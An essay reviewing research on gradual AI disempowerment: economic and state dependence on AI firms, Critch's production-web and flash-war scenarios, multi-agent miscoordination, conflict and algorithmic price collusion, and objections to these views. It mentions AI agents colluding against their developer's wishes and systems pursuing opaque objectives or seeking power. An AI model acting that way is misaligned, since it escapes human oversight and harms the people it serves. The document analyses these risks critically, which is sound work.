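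Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Most of a café's customers can buy coffee because somebody pays them to work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, which would leave workers without other tasks to move to.

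The shift from human workers to AI could begin before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to do the accounts by the time she graduates won't train as an accountant. Firms then find fewer accountants to hire, so they have more reason to buy the AI. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. Rising wages therefore wouldn't prove that workers were safe.

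Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Culture depends on people too, because ideas spread through their followers. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, have almost died out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence limits how harmful an idea can become, because a community it ruins can't keep spreading it. If AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed most of what circulates, an idea could spread without human followers.

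Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so it entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. But people spread Sydney because they found it entertaining, so the case shows that machines can help an idea persist, not that they can sustain one without people.

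A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey, and soldiers sometimes refuse. Even a dictator has to keep his police and army reasonably content. Armed machines and automated surveillance could free him from depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated troops, so they would have less reason to keep those policies if machines did the work and the fighting.

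### A state that lives on AI companies

Taxes show how people in a peaceful democracy might lose control of their institutions. Suppose a country of ten million adults raises £100 billion a year, mostly by taxing wages. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work, and the government raises twice as much, mostly by taxing AI companies.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | £80 billion | £10 billion |
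| Taxes on companies | £20 billion | £190 billion |
| Tax lost if half the workers strike for a month | £3.3 billion | £0.4 billion |
| The same loss as a share of revenue | 3.3% | 0.2% |

The government can now pay every adult £12,000 a year, which costs £120 billion, so many people may live better than their parents did. But a strike hardly affects the treasury any more. If three AI companies pay equal shares of the £190 billion, any one of them can threaten to take £63 billion abroad. A minister with time for only one meeting has a good reason to see the company rather than the strikers.

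The government's reasons for spending money also change. While people still do most of the jobs, £1 billion of training that raises their wages by £5 billion over their careers would bring in £1.5 billion in tax at a rate of 30%. If AI has taken most of the jobs, the same training might raise wages by only £0.5 billion and bring in £150 million. A treasury that looked only at revenue would then close the colleges and build power stations for data centres.

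Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. Voters asked the state to share out the wealth because the economy no longer did so, and now they rely on the state for their income. They can no longer withhold money from the government, which can now cut off their income.

The real-world comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues say that such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and that people who pay no tax take less part in politics. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should pass taxes on AI early, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. It overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of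 Saudi Arabia or Oman. Saudi Arabia illustrates the worry better, since many of its citizens are comfortable but have little say in how the country is run.

Oil is only moderate evidence for the mechanism. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when it found oil in 1938, and Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969. Both have stayed that way, so oil income may preserve whatever form of government a country already has. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that didn't need its workers. The treasury in the example considers only revenue, whereas real ministers also want to win elections.

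Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to give less protection than one might hope, because economic power can buy influence over laws and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did with its profits for decades. Some remedies also create new weaknesses. Asking the state to police AI propaganda gives it power over what voters read, and deciding more issues by direct vote gives propaganda more effect on the state. The paper suggests many partial measures but says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

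### Processes that continue whoever carries them out

The companies and ministers in this story could all be replaced without changing how it ends. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) compares this kind of process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and she catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Critch calls such a process robust because it recovers from disturbances, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter much who carries out which step.

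His main example is a story about a "production web". Companies buy software that advises managers and then let it replace them, because firms that keep their managers fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else. They sell people goods so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, and people die out.

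Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, whereas in the original the companies switched to digital currencies and left the banks behind. The ending stays the same because competition reverses every departure from it. For example, countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones until they loosen theirs.

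If a regulator shuts down the most reckless company, a competitor takes over its customers. Critch therefore wants people to reduce the competitive pressure and to make individual AI systems care about human survival. He doesn't think all such processes are bad, and he supports a proposal to have regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

Critch wrote all the versions of the story himself, so their common ending isn't evidence that competition leads there. The companies' human owners need oxygen as much as anyone, so it is unclear why they would let the machines consume it. Part of the answer is that the software in the story has opaque objectives left over from its training, which sounds like ordinary misalignment. The more persuasive part is that companies have often polluted air that their own shareholders breathe, because each one gained from its own pollution and bore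 only a small part of the harm.

### How obedient systems can fail together

AI systems can also do harm together when each one serves its own user. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three kinds of failure:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together.
- Conflict: agents with partly different goals end up with a worse result than they could have agreed on.
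- Collusion: agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete.

To show miscoordination, the researchers trained one model on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which they took to require pulling over to the left. Although both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through, they failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

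As evidence of conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which groups of AI agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In another experiment, five models ran eight imaginary countries, and all five showed some escalation even when the countries began on neutral terms.

The example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which began in 2017 to set prices with algorithms, using data on competitors, the weather and past sales. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing sellers. The researchers who measured this concluded that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high without anyone needing to tell them to collude.

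The laboratory results come from models that were old by 2026, and more capable models may do better. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as systems become better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because more capable agents may be better at getting what they want at others' expense. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents suggests that newer models can cooperate very effectively when their developer doesn't want them to.

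The petrol stations come closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Each algorithm raised its owner's profit, as the owner wanted, but the market served drivers less well. The harm was modest, and researchers could measure it. For this to become a catastrophe, the same thing would have to happen in many markets and institutions, and people would have to be unable to correct it.

### Slow and sudden catastrophes

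In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two ways AI could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. The decisive hypothesis is that a very powerful system causes an abrupt disaster, for example when an agent seeks control because control would help it reach its goal. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from some final shock.

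She illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, and governments watch everyone. Then AI-driven cyberattacks cut off electricity on three continents. A society without the earlier damage might have survived the blackout, but in this one markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

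Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic also shows that a connected world can recover from such a shock, so her reply makes a global crisis more believable without showing that the damage would be permanent.

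Her distinction concerns how a catastrophe develops, not whether any AI sought power. One of Critch's stories, the "flash war", is sudden, but no AI in it seeks power. Two countries each deter the other with automatic retaliation, and a faulty sensor starts a war that kills everyone. In another version, people make the final decision, but the same false alarm misleads them.

| Scenario | Does an AI have to seek power? | How the catastrophe develops |
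|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's power-seeking systems | Yes | Suddenly or over years |
| Critch's flash war | No | Suddenly, after a false alarm |
| Kasirzadeh's story of 2040 | No | Slow weakening, then a sudden collapse |
| Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment | No | Slowly, perhaps without any collapse |

Institutions in the last scenario could keep running smoothly. Kasirzadeh recommends many separate bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. These bodies would be good at noticing a series of small disasters, but they might miss a change that came with growing wealth and falling crime.

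### Votes, property and legal authority

One objection is that people would still own the companies, elect the governments and write the laws. AI could do all the work and still have to obey people. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a version of this point about companies that AI systems run and people own. The profits from automation have to go to somebody, and a human owner doesn't want to let an AI spend the company's money on its own aims.

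Kulveit and colleagues give an example from Beren Millidge. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages, but lost power to entrepreneurs anyway. Aristocrats could have bought shares in railways, however, and people today can buy a fund that owns a piece of every company. Whether such investments would preserve their owners' position depends on how much the owners spend. Suppose a fund earns 10% a year, and a family spends 7% and reinvests the rest. In 30 years the family's wealth grows to 2.4 times its original size. A company that reinvests everything grows to more than 17 times its original size, so the family's wealth relative to the company's falls to about a seventh of what it was. A family that could live on 1% would keep about three quarters of its relative wealth.

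Property therefore protects people who own a lot of it. It does little for someone who lives on wages and has no shares, who would need the state to protect her. Owners also depend on the state, because property protects them only if courts and police enforce their rights.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people keep their formal powers but lose their effective influence. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI systems which law to pass, how to write it and what the existing law says. Parliament would still vote, but a member who disliked the AI's answer would have nobody else to ask.

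This is a real danger, but parliaments can anticipate it. They could pay for a staff of human lawyers, require people to make certain decisions, or forbid AI systems to own assets. Kulveit and colleagues propose several such rules but expect them to be mainly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and a country that restricts AI may lose influence to one that doesn't.

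### Whether aligned AI would warn people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its user isn't enough to keep people in control, because users can see the danger and still be unable to avoid it alone. An aligned AI chief executive would presumably tell the board that its company was helping to push people out of the economy, but the board might be unable to prevent that on its own.

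Suppose each of ten banks can save £5 million by dismissing its loan officers. Each bank that does so leaves fewer people in the industry who could spot an error in the model all ten share, and this loss of oversight costs every bank £1 million. A bank that acts alone gains £4 million. If all ten do it, each saves £5 million but loses £10 million, and ends up £5 million worse off. An honest adviser would still have to tell each bank that it gains by dismissing its officers, whatever the others do.

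The adviser could also suggest that the banks make an agreement. Hammond and colleagues note that AI might help resolve conflicts by finding compromises, mediating and checking that everyone keeps their promises. This could be a powerful remedy, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves want AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But an agreement among ten banks' AI systems could just as easily raise the price of loans, because the skill that would help companies avoid a race to the bottom would also help them collude. Somebody outside the agreement would therefore have to judge its purpose.

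A board might also tell its AI to consult the directors less often, because consulting them takes a week and rivals decide in a minute. The AI would be following instructions, but each year it would have less information about what the directors wanted.

### Whether the loss would be permanent

Narayanan and Kapoor consider systemic harms of this kind serious but unlikely to be existential. The disagreement is partly about what "existential" means, because Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe even if everybody survives. They also think extinction could follow, since people need a lot of land and energy that machines could use for something else. According to their paper, Critch wrote in 2024 that there was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand over control in a way that led to its extinction. This is a personal judgement,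 and the paper reports no calculation behind it.

Whether people could recover remains in dispute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that terrible regimes have always eventually fallen because they needed people and failed to support them, a weakness an automated state wouldn't have.

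The argument depends on AI replacing people almost completely. If some essential work still required people, even a small group of them would have plenty of influence, just as a few thousand air traffic controllers can bring a country's airports to a halt. But that influence would belong to the workers, not the public, and they might use it mainly to raise their own pay.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. The feedback loops they describe always make matters worse, whereas real people form movements, go on strike and change the law. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI will take everyone's job could cause a revolt long before AI does so.

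This criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether people would notice and organise. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion. Their answer explains how resistance might lose, but it doesn't justify leaving the struggle out of the forecast. Jedlička thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself. If he is right, a quiet loss of control is less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, and a violent one is more likely.

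### Evidence and early signs

Research from 2025 and 2026 has clarified parts of the mechanism but has not tested all of it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic story as a flowchart in which general AI displaces workers, who then can't afford to live. The chart shows where people might intervene, such as by meeting the needs of those who lose their jobs, but its causal links are untested assumptions.

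In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), steady progress in AI could reduce human work either gradually or suddenly. If people and machines work together in the same firms, the human share of the work can fall smoothly as AI improves. If some firms employ only people and others use only machines, a small improvement can make machine production cheaper than human production and wipe out the human firms all at once. In the sudden case, employment figures would look healthy until shortly before the collapse.

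Economic data show the conditions for the change more clearly than the change itself. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) finds faster adoption of AI by firms, large and concentrated investment, millions of working robots and rising demand for electricity. It concludes that an economy run by agents isn't yet an established fact, and that people still set the goals and are responsible. It calls for data from particular industries on how often people override the machines.

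*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in people's real use of language models. It warns that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well, though it doesn't treat following an AI's advice as a problem in itself. Such teams could spread long before AI systems worked independently. But evidence about individual users can't show whether a government or a market has stopped responding to people, and the paper describes gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem than the kind it studies.

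Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that governments could track across whole societies: AI's share of national income, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, the share of popular books and videos made by people, and how hard new laws are to understand. Labour's share of American income has been stable at around 60% for a century, so a lasting fall would be striking, though it could have causes other than AI.

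Most of these figures measure how much institutions still need people. The theory also predicts that institutions will serve people less as they need them less, so a test has to measure both. Researchers could compare regions where wage-tax revenue shrinks quickly with regions where it shrinks slowly, and check whether public spending continues to follow what voters say they want. If spending follows voters' wishes equally closely in both, that would be evidence against the central claim. If it stops following them first where governments depend least on workers, that would be a serious early sign of the loss of control the theory predicts.

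Small losses of control are harder to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may notice them only after giving up their authority, and suggests studying military systems over time. An army could record how often its officers reject a target that an AI recommends. If the rate fell from 20% to 1%, either the system had improved or the officers had stopped checking its recommendations. The army could find out which by including some deliberately wrong targets in exercises. A ministry could switch off its AI for a week every year to see whether its staff can still do the work.
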